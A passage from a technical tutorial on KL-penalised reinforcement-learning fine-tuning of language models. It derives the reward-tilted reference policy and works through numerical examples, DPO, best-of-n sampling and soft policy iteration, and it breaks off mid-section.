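# Reweighting a reference policy by reward: soft policy iteration and the role of the temperature

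## The reference model, the reward and the penalty for moving away

In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, some procedure gives each response a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In the best solution to the penalised problem, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A constant called the temperature sets how strongly the reward counts. Soft policy iteration extends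 the same operation to chains of decisions, where each choice has to take account of future rewards.

### Policies, rewards and fine-tuning

A policy, written π, assigns a probability to every available action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the text a user supplies, and the action is a response y. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists how this differs from the classical setting of a robot or a game. The response usually doesn't influence the next prompt, so one prompt and one response make a complete episode, and the reward applies to the response as a whole. We can also treat each token (a word or a fragment of one) as an action and the text so far as the situation, as Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) did in *Sequence Tutor* for melodies and for molecules written as strings. The two descriptions are compatible because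 the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

Rewards for language models come mainly from learned reward models and verifiers. A learned reward model is a second network that predicts human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked for the best. They fitted a network r so that the chosen continuation had a high value of exp(r) relative to the sum of exp(r) over all four. A verifier is a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and returns a pass or a fail. A learned reward model is a proxy for what people want and can be wrong. A verifier is harder to exploit on the property it checks, but it checks nothing else.

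Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved set of the network's parameters. In the recipe that Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT, developers first train the checkpoint to answer questions by imitating roughly 10,000 examples. They then train a reward model (on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT) and run reinforcement learning (on 31,000). In each round of reinforcement learning, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the parameters towards the responses that scored well. A frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, called the reference policy or π_ref, computes its own probability for each response.

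### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe how a policy distributes its probability. Entropy measures spread:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For k possible responses, it ranges from zero, when one response has all the probability, to log k, when all k are equally likely.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures departure from the reference:

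KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref, so a finite penalty rules out responses the reference could never produce. The order of the arguments matters because KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) generally differ.

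In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages of fiction cheerfully and aimed for a divergence of 10 nats. At that divergence, the probabilities of a typical continuation under the tuned and original models differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, as a geometric mean. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the factor is only about 1.5 per token if spread evenly.

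### The penalised objective

For a given prompt, the objective is

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π[r] is the average reward of responses sampled from π and β is a positive number, the temperature. A large β makes departures expensive and keeps the policy near the reference. A small β leaves the policy freer to pursue reward. Training then averages the objective over prompts.

Ziegler and colleagues include the penalty in the reward by subtracting β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] from the score of each sampled response. The average of this modified score is exactly the objective above. They fixed β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and at 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For the fiction tasks, they instead adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference.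 These values of β are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward, since doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the original model's responses.

Without a penalty, training favours the policy with the highest average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several that tie, even if the reward is flawless. People seldom want a model that can write only one thing. Ziegler and colleagues also had a more practical reason for the penalty, because their reward model was trained on samples from the original model and its scores were reliable only for similar text. They also relied on the penalty to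 keep the text coherent and on topic, since they had asked the labellers to judge only style.

An older objective in reinforcement learning has no reference model and pays the policy directly for spread:

E_π[r] + β H(π)

This is the maximum-entropy objective. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it as a special case of the penalised one. Suppose the reference is uniform over k responses, so that π_ref(y) = 1/k for each. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

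KL(π‖uniform) = log k − H(π)

and the penalised objective becomes E_π[r] + β H(π) − β log k. The last term is the same for every policy, so the two objectives have the same maximiser.

The KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus only when the reference is uniform. In general, −KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(y)], so the penalised objective contains the entropy bonus and a second bonus for responses that are probable under the reference. For text, the second bonus matters more. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 10¹¹² strings of 24 tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense, and a uniform reference gives each the same probability as a string of English. When they removed the KL penalty, the model produced gibberish, even with an entropy bonus in its place.

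### Four responses

A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference model can produce only four responses, A to D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and that their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The better the response, the less often the reference produces it. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

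The next section proves this. π* is usually called the Gibbs or Boltzmann policy, but "tilted policy" is shorter and reminds readers that the reward tilts an existing distribution. Z is the normalising constant, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. Here is the calculation at β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
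| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.263 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.357 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.292 |
| D | 0.01 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.201 | 0.088 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z = 2.281 | 1.000 |

Response D becomes almost nine times as probable but remains the least likely of the four. The average reward rises from 0.51 to about 1.20, at a divergence of about 0.38 nats, so the objective is about 0.82. By comparison, staying at the reference has zero divergence and an objective of 0.51. Always answering D gets the full reward of 3, but its divergence is log 100, about 4.61 nats, which brings the objective down to −1.61.

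With a uniform reference, the same rewards and temperature give quite different probabilities: 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. D is now the most likely because it starts from 0.25 instead of 0.01. Korbak and his co-authors interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, the results differ because the same evidence is applied to different priors.

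### A warning about β

Authors use β to mean different things. In physics it is conventionally the inverse temperature, and some machine learning papers follow that convention, so a large β in them means that the reward influences the policy strongly and the reference weakly. Other authors, including Ziegler and colleagues, use β for the coefficient on the KL penalty. From here on, β means that coefficient, which is the temperature, and λ = 1/β is the inverse temperature, as in Dymetman's notation. Jaques and colleagues write the temperature as c and divide the reward by it instead of multiplying the penalty by it, which gives the same best policy.

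A second source of confusion is the sampling temperature, a setting familiar to most users of language models. It divides the network's raw scores for the next token before they become probabilities, and it involves no reward. An experiment can use both a sampling temperature and a KL penalty. For the fiction tasks, Ziegler and colleagues sharpened their original model with a sampling temperature of 0.7, took the sharpened model as the reference, and then applied a KL penalty with its own β.

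### Where the formula comes from

Ludwig Boltzmann arrived at the exponential form in 1868 while studying gases in thermal equilibrium, where the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), with a physical constant to fix the units. Josiah Willard Gibbs developed the modern general version in 1902. In the tilted policy, reward takes the place of negative energy. In the simplest physical case every state starts with equal weight, so raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly, which is why people associate high temperature with disorder. That association does not hold when the reference is far from uniform, because at a high temperature the tilted policy returns to the reference, however narrow it is.

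Statisticians know the version with an arbitrary starting distribution as exponential tilting, and often credit the actuary Fredrik Esscher with formalising it first. Insurers and financial mathematicians still use it under his name, and it is a standard tool for simulating rare events.

The penalty for moving away from the reference came from control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time. Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005) recast a class of noisy control problems as problems in statistical mechanics. His *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* gives the transformation that makes this useful. It turns the non-linear equation for the best control into a linear one, whose solution can be estimated by simulating random paths forward instead of computing backward from the goal. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov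 decision problems* (NeurIPS 2006) reached a related result for systems with discrete states. His controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and is penalised by the KL divergence from what the system would do if left alone. Todorov's lecture slides (2014) write the cost of a step as q(x) + KL(u‖p), where q is the cost of being in state x, u is the controlled behaviour and p the "passive dynamics". With −q as the reward and p as the reference, minimising this cost is the same as maximising the penalised objective at β = 1. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Theodorou and Todorov connected Kappen's and Todorov's problems in 2012.

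Brian Ziebart's work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, from 2008 onwards, led to the same exponential form without a reference model. Jaques and colleagues describe this approach as KL control with a flat prior, the special case where the reference policy is uniform. Their paper applied the penalty to pretrained sequence models. They kept a fixed copy of a network trained on existing melodies, rewarded a second copy for obeying rules of music theory, and penalised it for moving away from the fixed copy.

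Ziegler and colleagues took the KL constraint from Jaques and colleagues, applied it to a large language model with rewards learned from people, and stated the tilted formula in passing. Jaques and colleagues cite both Todorov and Kappen and derive their method from KL control, so Dymetman's claim that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered the control theorists' results independently is too strong for these early papers. A fairer description is that the formula was passed on without its proof. In a footnote to *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) remark that Ziegler and colleagues had given it "without reference or derivation", and they supply a short proof. They also call β a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

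## Why the best policy is the reference multiplied by an exponential of reward

The usual derivation of the tilted policy maximises the penalised objective, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. A shorter proof rewrites the objective so that its maximum is obvious. It needs only algebra and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions.

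### The proof

Fix a prompt and write J(π) for the penalised objective:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Both terms are averages over responses sampled from π, so they fit under a single average:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Now take the definition of the tilted policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log (π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

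Substitute this for r(y) in the objective:

J(π) = E_π[ β log (π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

The π_ref terms cancel, and β log Z is a constant, so it comes out of the average:

J(π) = β log Z − β E_π[ log (π(y)/π*(y)) ] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π* and negative for every other policy. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π*). This divergence compares π with π*, whereas the penalty in the original objective compares π with the reference.

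In the example with responses A to D and rewards 0 to 3, β log Z is about 0.82 at β = 1. Staying at the reference falls short of that by about 0.31. Always answering D falls short by −log 0.088 ≈ 2.43, because D has probability 0.088 under π*.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gave essentially this proof for language models, and Dymetman later derived the result from a more general identity. The algebra is older than both derivations. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the result to agents whose weights are hidden, describes the algebra as the same argument that justifies variational inference, a standard method in Bayesian statistics. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) starts from the shortfall and treats reinforcement learning as a search for the distribution nearest to π*.

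The best policy has an exponential form because it must give every response the same penalised score, r(y) − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y)), a property that *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) emphasises. If one response scored higher than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the objective. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so the ratio has to grow exponentially with reward to keep the scores equal. In the example, A scores 0 − log (0.263/0.60) and D scores 3 − log (0.088/0.01), and both come to 0.82. The common score is β log Z, which *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) interprets as a "soft" value of the reference policy. This idea becomes important when there is a chain of decisions instead of one.

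### Conditions

Z has to be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is when there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper limit, so Z is finite with a pass-or-fail verifier or a maximum response length. Z can be infinite when responses can be arbitrarily long and the reward grows with length. Suppose the reference stops with probability 1% after each token and the reward is 0.1 per token. Each extra token multiplies the reference probability by 0.99 and the exponential by exp(0.1/β), so Z is finite only if β exceeds about 9.95. Below that value there is no best policy, because longer and longer responses raise the objective without limit.

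The tilted policy gives zero probability to responses that the reference cannot produce, as the penalty requires, and positive probability to all others unless their reward is minus infinity. A low finite reward can therefore make a response rare but not impossible.

The maximum is over all distributions, but a neural network can represent only some of them. The identity still holds for those, so the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*).

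### Odds, constants and scale

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

Under the best policy, the odds between two responses are their reference odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β, and they don't depend on any other response. In the example, the reference odds of D against A are 1 to 60. D's reward is higher by 3, so at β = 1 the odds rise by a factor of about 20, to roughly 1 to 3. D and A are equally likely when the reward difference equals β log 60, or about 4.09β, so D is more likely than A once β is below about 0.73.

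So β is the reward difference that multiplies the odds of two responses by e, which is a clearer meaning than Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues allowed. If the reward comes from human comparisons, we can interpret it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices. In this model, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Suppose labellers prefer the better of two responses three times out of four. The log-odds are log 3, so tilting at β = 1 multiplies the better response's odds by 3, while tilting at β = 0.1 multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. With an unscaled reward of this kind, a policy tilted at β = 0.1 will almost always choose the mildly preferred response over the other, unless the reference strongly favours the other.

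Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This is convenient for reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt.

Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on π* as dividing β by c. Other changes to the reward, such as squaring it, alter π* in ways that no change of β can undo, even when they preserve the ranking of the responses.

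### The smallest departure for a given reward

The tilted policy is also the closest to the reference among all policies with the same average reward. This holds whether or not one accepts β as the right weight on divergence.

To see this, let q be any policy with the same average reward as π*. By the identity, J(q) = J(π*) − β KL(q‖π*). Write out both objectives, cancel the equal rewards and divide by β:

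KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(q‖π*)

The last term is positive unless q is π*, so any other q is further from the reference than π* is. Dymetman derives this as a Pythagorean theorem, in which divergences add as squared lengths do in a right-angled triangle.

At β = 1, the tilted policy in the example has an average reward of 1.20 and a divergence of 0.38 nats. A cruder policy that answers D outright 28% of the time and otherwise samples from the reference has the same average reward, but its divergence is 0.73 nats, almost twice as much.

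The same property applies when developers limit divergence instead of penalizing it. If they maximize average reward with divergence capped at 0.38 nats, the best policy is again the tilted policy at β = 1. A policy with higher reward and no more divergence would have a higher J than the tilted policy, which the proof rules out.

### The Bayesian reading

The Bayesian reading uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then renormalises. Korbak, Perez and Buckley make this reading precise by defining the evidence as an event O, which means roughly that the output is optimal. At β = 1, the probability of O given response y is exp(r(y)). A probability can't exceed one, so they require rewards to be zero or negative. If r(y) is the log-probability that y is inoffensive, then π* is exactly the reference model conditioned on its output being inoffensive.

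The restriction to negative rewards matters little when the reward has an upper limit, because subtracting a constant does not change π*. Subtracting 3 in the example gives A to D likelihoods of about 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. We can then sample from π* by drawing a response from the reference, keeping it with probability equal to its likelihood, and drawing again if it is rejected. The kept responses follow π* exactly, and at β = 1 about 11% of draws are kept. At β = 0.5 each likelihood is squared, as if a response had to pass the same random check twice.

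The identity also has a Bayesian interpretation. With rewards on this scale and β = 1, log Z is the log-probability of the evidence, and J(π) is a lower bound on it, with a gap of KL(π‖π*). Variational inference approximates a posterior by maximizing this bound, so fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference with a language model as the approximating distribution.

This reading is useful because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. A fine-tuned model can perform badly because the reward defines a bad target or because training never got close to a good one, and these problems have different remedies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They point out that maximising reward alone leads to collapse, while generative distributional control works well by minimising a divergence that doesn't correspond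 to any reinforcement learning objective. They therefore attribute the success of fine-tuning to minimising a divergence.

But the algebra can't show that π* is the distribution people should want. It lets us treat any reference as a "prior" and any reward with a finite Z as a "likelihood", however poor they are. Bayes' rule doesn't determine β either. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their account offers limited help with such choices. They also say it doesn't yet explain Bai and colleagues' finding that average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence during training.

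One commenter on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* raised a more basic objection, arguing that the best action isn't random and that anyone who wants ten different answers should put diversity into the reward. On this view, staying close to web text is something of a hack, useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Another commenter doubted that people will ever give good enough feedback on a goal like "actually say the truth", and so saw closeness to existing data as a safeguard. This commenter also wanted a model that predicts the world, for which the right target is a conditioned version of the original distribution. A further reply attributed the disagreement to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

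That diagnosis seems right. The Bayesian reading correctly describes what the penalised objective computes, but it is a reason to use the objective only for someone who already considers the reference a good prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the reading for predictive models, adds that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold.

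### Policy gradient

For a real language model nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible response. Policy gradient methods get round this by adjusting the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises J. Since J(π_θ) = β log Z − β KL(π_θ‖π*) and Z doesn't depend on θ, the same direction lowers KL(π_θ‖π*). Researchers call this divergence the reverse KL, and KL(π*‖π_θ) the forward KL. The gradient is

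∇J = E_π_θ[ ( r(y) − β log (π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) ) ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

The quantity in the large brackets is the penalised score, and each update moves the log-probability of a sampled response in proportion to it. The score also depends on θ, so differentiating it gives a further term, −β E_π_θ[∇ log π_θ(y)]. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that this term is zero, because it is proportional to the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always one. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline such as the average score from every response's score doesn't change the expected direction of the updates, and it makes them less noisy. At π* all the scores are equal, so subtracting their average makes every sampled update zero.

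The vanishing term can also lead to a programming mistake. The sample average of log (π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. But if a programmer adds this average to the training loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed, the expected gradient is just the vanishing term, so on average the penalty does not pull the policy towards the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines cases like this, where unbiased estimates of the divergence produce biased gradients. In its experiments, configurations with unbiased gradients produced better models, both on tasks like those in training and on others.

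The gradient formula also assumes that the responses come from the current policy. In a small experiment in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data*, they came from the reference instead, and the KL-penalised policy gradient failed to converge to π*. AGRO, an algorithm that builds on the fact that all penalised scores are equal at the optimum, did converge.

The reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples, so it heavily penalises a policy for producing responses that π* makes very unlikely. It penalises a policy less for neglecting some of the responses π* favours. The forward KL does the opposite. Both are zero only at π*, so the choice between them matters mainly when training stops early or the network can't represent π*.

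### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They use the formula in reverse, to write the reward in terms of its best policy:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt x. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Only the difference in rewards matters, so β log Z(x) cancels. That leaves a loss that developers can compute from the policy, the reference and a set of human comparisons:

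−log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. Training is ordinary classification on a fixed dataset, with no sampling from the model. Each update raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. It gives most weight to pairs where the policy's implied reward, β log (π_θ/π_ref), is higher for y_l than for y_w. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

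Under mild assumptions, any reward can be put in this form by subtracting β log Z(x), which changes neither the preferences it implies nor its best policy. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that their method controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

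The guarantee depends on the data, however. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the comparisons cover all the responses, the policy that minimises the loss is π*. With a finite dataset, the loss constrains only the responses that labellers compared. It stays the same if the probabilities of y_w and y_l both fall by the same factor, and it doesn't determine which responses gain the lost probability. Policy gradient training, by contrast, applies the KL penalty to responses sampled from the current policy.

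### Reweighting samples and soft best-of-n

Another approach leaves the reference model as it is and reweights what it produces. Draw n responses y₁ to y_n from the reference and give each the weight

w_i = exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β)

Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. The sum in the denominator, divided by n, is an estimate of Z. We can use the weighted sample to estimate averages under π* or to train a new model. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly takes a group of sampled responses, multiplies the policy's relative probabilities within the group by an exponential of reward, and fits the policy to the result. The normalising constant within the group is a sum of only a few terms.

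The weights become very uneven at low temperatures, because good responses are rare under the reference and a few draws get most of the weight. By a standard rule for effective sample size, 1,000 draws from the reference in the four-response example are equivalent to about 440 independent draws from π* at β = 1, but only about 72 at β = 0.5.

To produce a single response, we can pick one of the n draws at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces this procedure and proves how fast it approaches π*. If P_n is the distribution of the selected response, then

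KL(π*‖P_n) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference divided by the square of its mean. In the example, V is about 1.26 at β = 1, so 16 draws bring the procedure within about 0.08 nats of the target. As n grows, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n, and no better rate is possible in general.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the same work shows that the divergence is at most ε if β is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). By this rule, 16 samples are enough to keep the divergence within 0.1 nats at β = 0.5, 134 at β = 0.25, and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. The number of samples needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the inverse temperature.

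Other work bounds how far the selected response's distribution is from the reference. As n grows, an earlier worst-case bound approaches the range of the reward divided by β. In the example at β = 1, that limit is 3 nats, although the divergence itself approaches only 0.38. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a tighter bound that accounts for how rewards are distributed under the reference.

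### Best-of-n selection

If β goes to zero while n stays fixed, the procedure always picks the draw with the highest reward, which is called best-of-n selection. Developers use it widely because it requires no training and no access to the model's probabilities.

To work out its distribution, suppose there are no ties and every individual response is very unlikely. Replace each response by its quantile u, the reference probability of getting a response that scores no higher. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so the winner's quantile has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence from the reference is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) log u under this density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

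log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is about 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that produces two responses with equal probability. The best-of-n policy can at most always choose the better one, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely response. If no response has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the error at n = 16 is below 0.005 nats. That condition is plausible for long, open-ended answers but fails for a question with a one-word answer.

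The order of the arguments matters a good deal here. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), by n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16. Best-of-16 makes the reference's low-scoring responses extremely rare, and this has little effect on KL(π‖π_ref).

The density n uⁿ⁻¹ equals n exp((n − 1) log u), which is the uniform density multiplied by an exponential. Best-of-n is therefore a tilted policy whose reward is log u, the logarithm of the quantile, and whose inverse temperature is n − 1. When n = 1, the inverse temperature is zero and the policy is the reference policy. When n = 16, the temperature β is 1/15. *BOND* (2024) derives this equivalence, with a correction for responses that have appreciable probability.

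But n is an inverse temperature only for that rank-based reward. Doubling all the original rewards halves the effective temperature of the tilted policy but doesn't affect best-of-n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, identify when the two policies coincide for a single output with no tied rewards. Under the reference, the original reward has to be distributed as a fixed maximum minus an exponentially distributed amount, which makes it a linear function of log u.

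In other cases, best-of-n diverges from the reference more than necessary for the reward it achieves. The table compares best-of-16 in the four-response example with the tilted policy at β ≈ 0.53, which has the same average reward.

| | Reference | Best-of-16 | Tilted, β ≈ 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.600 | 0.0003 | 0.065 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.212 |
| C (reward 2) | 0.090 | 0.666 | 0.418 |
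| D (reward 3) | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.305 |
| Average reward | 0.51 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

Best-of-16 almost eliminates A and concentrates on C, because D appears among 16 draws only 15% of the time. The tilted policy keeps some probability on A, puts more on D than best-of-16 does, and stays closer to the reference.

For long responses the two policies can become similar. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved this for independent tokens with rewards that add up over the sequence, when n grows exponentially with the response's length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of preceding text. They showed that the divergence between the two policies, divided by the length, goes to zero, though the total divergence can still grow. The exponential growth in n also means that large departures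 from the reference require many samples. To reach the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set as their target for cheerful fiction, best-of-n would need at least about 60,000 samples per response.

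## Soft policy iteration with a reference policy

The tilted policy chooses among complete responses, each with a known reward. In many problems, the policy must instead choose a sequence of actions. A robot moves, observes its new position and moves again, and a language model writes its response one token at a time. The value of an action then depends on the actions that follow it, which depend on the policy. Soft policy iteration handles this dependence by alternating between two steps. It computes the value of each action assuming the current policy chooses all later actions, then forms a new policy by reweighting the reference by the exponential of those values.

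### States, transitions and discounting

The usual framework is a Markov decision process. In state s, the policy takes action y with probability π(y|s). The action earns reward r(s, y), and the system moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, y). The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. When each token of a language model's response is an action, the state is the text so far, and the transition deterministically appends the token. In robotics or a card game, the same action from the same state can lead to different next states.

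Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the total reward finite when the process never ends. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that discounting by γ is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ, after every action, that the process ends permanently, with no further reward. At γ = 0.99, the process would last 100 steps on average. Fine-tuning of language models usually uses γ = 1, since responses end anyway.

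The soft value V_π(s) is the expected future reward from state s under π, minus β times the expected future KL divergence from the reference. A companion quantity, Q_π(s, y), is the soft value of taking action y first and following π afterwards:

Q_π(s, y) = r(s, y) + γ E[V_π(s′)]

V_π(s) = E_π[Q_π(s, y)] − β KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s))

The expectation in the definition of Q is over the next state. V includes the penalty for the current action, but Q does not, because Q is defined for a fixed action.

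### Evaluation and improvement

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, set out soft policy iteration for the maximum-entropy objective, where the reference is in effect uniform. (They write the temperature as α.) The evaluation step starts from any guess at Q and repeatedly replaces it:

Q(s, y) ← r(s, y) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = E_π[Q(s, y) − β log π(y|s)]

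This replacement is a soft Bellman backup. Their first lemma is that repeated backups converge to the soft Q of π. While π stays fixed, the entropy at the next state can be treated as part of the reward. This reduces the problem to ordinary policy evaluation, in which each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, the value they used in their experiments, about 690 backups are enough to cut the error a thousandfold. The lemma assumes that rewards are bounded and that the number of actions is finite, so the entropy is at most the logarithm of that number.

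The improvement step then chooses a new distribution for each state:

π_new(·|s) = the member of Π that minimises KL(π′(·|s)‖exp(Q_old(s, ·)/β)/Z(s))

Π is the set of policies that the designer allows, such as all Gaussian distributions. If Π contains every distribution, the minimum is zero and the new policy is the normalised exponential itself. Otherwise, the new policy is the policy in Π nearest to that exponential in reverse KL. The second lemma is that Q_new(s, y) ≥ Q_old(s, y) for every state and action. From the two lemmas, Haarnoja and colleagues derive the theorem that alternating the two steps from any policy in Π converges to a policy whose soft Q is at least as high as that of any other policy in Π, for every state and action.

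The guarantee therefore covers only the best policy in Π, which may be much worse than the best policy overall. It also requires a single policy in Π to be the minimiser in every state. This is possible with a table because the designer can set each state's distribution separately. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so a change that improves the policy in one state can make it worse in another, and the proof no longer holds. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the exact algorithm is feasible only with tables. Their practical version, soft actor-critic, uses one network for Q and another for the policy and alternates gradient steps on the two. It learned to turn a valve with a robotic hand, using camera images, in about 20 hours. This result is good evidence for the approximation, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because the theorem assumes a finite number of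 actions and a robot's actions are continuous.

The theorem describes the limit only by comparing it with other policies. Ma (2023), in *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges*, identifies it. If Π contains every policy that is a normalised exponential, the limit satisfies

V(s) = β log Σ_y exp( (r(s, y) + γ E[V(s′)])/β )

An earlier algorithm, soft Q-learning, solves this equation directly, so the two methods end at the same policy. The result follows easily from the theorem. At the limit, improvement no longer changes the policy, so the policy is exp(Q/β)/Z, and substituting this into the definition of V gives β log Z. Ma also states the version with a KL penalty towards a prior policy, appealing to "similar justifications" without writing them out. That version is relevant to fine-tuning, and its proof is short.

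### Why the soft value cannot fall

With a reference policy, the improvement step becomes

π_new(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) exp(Q_old(s, y)/β) / Z(s)

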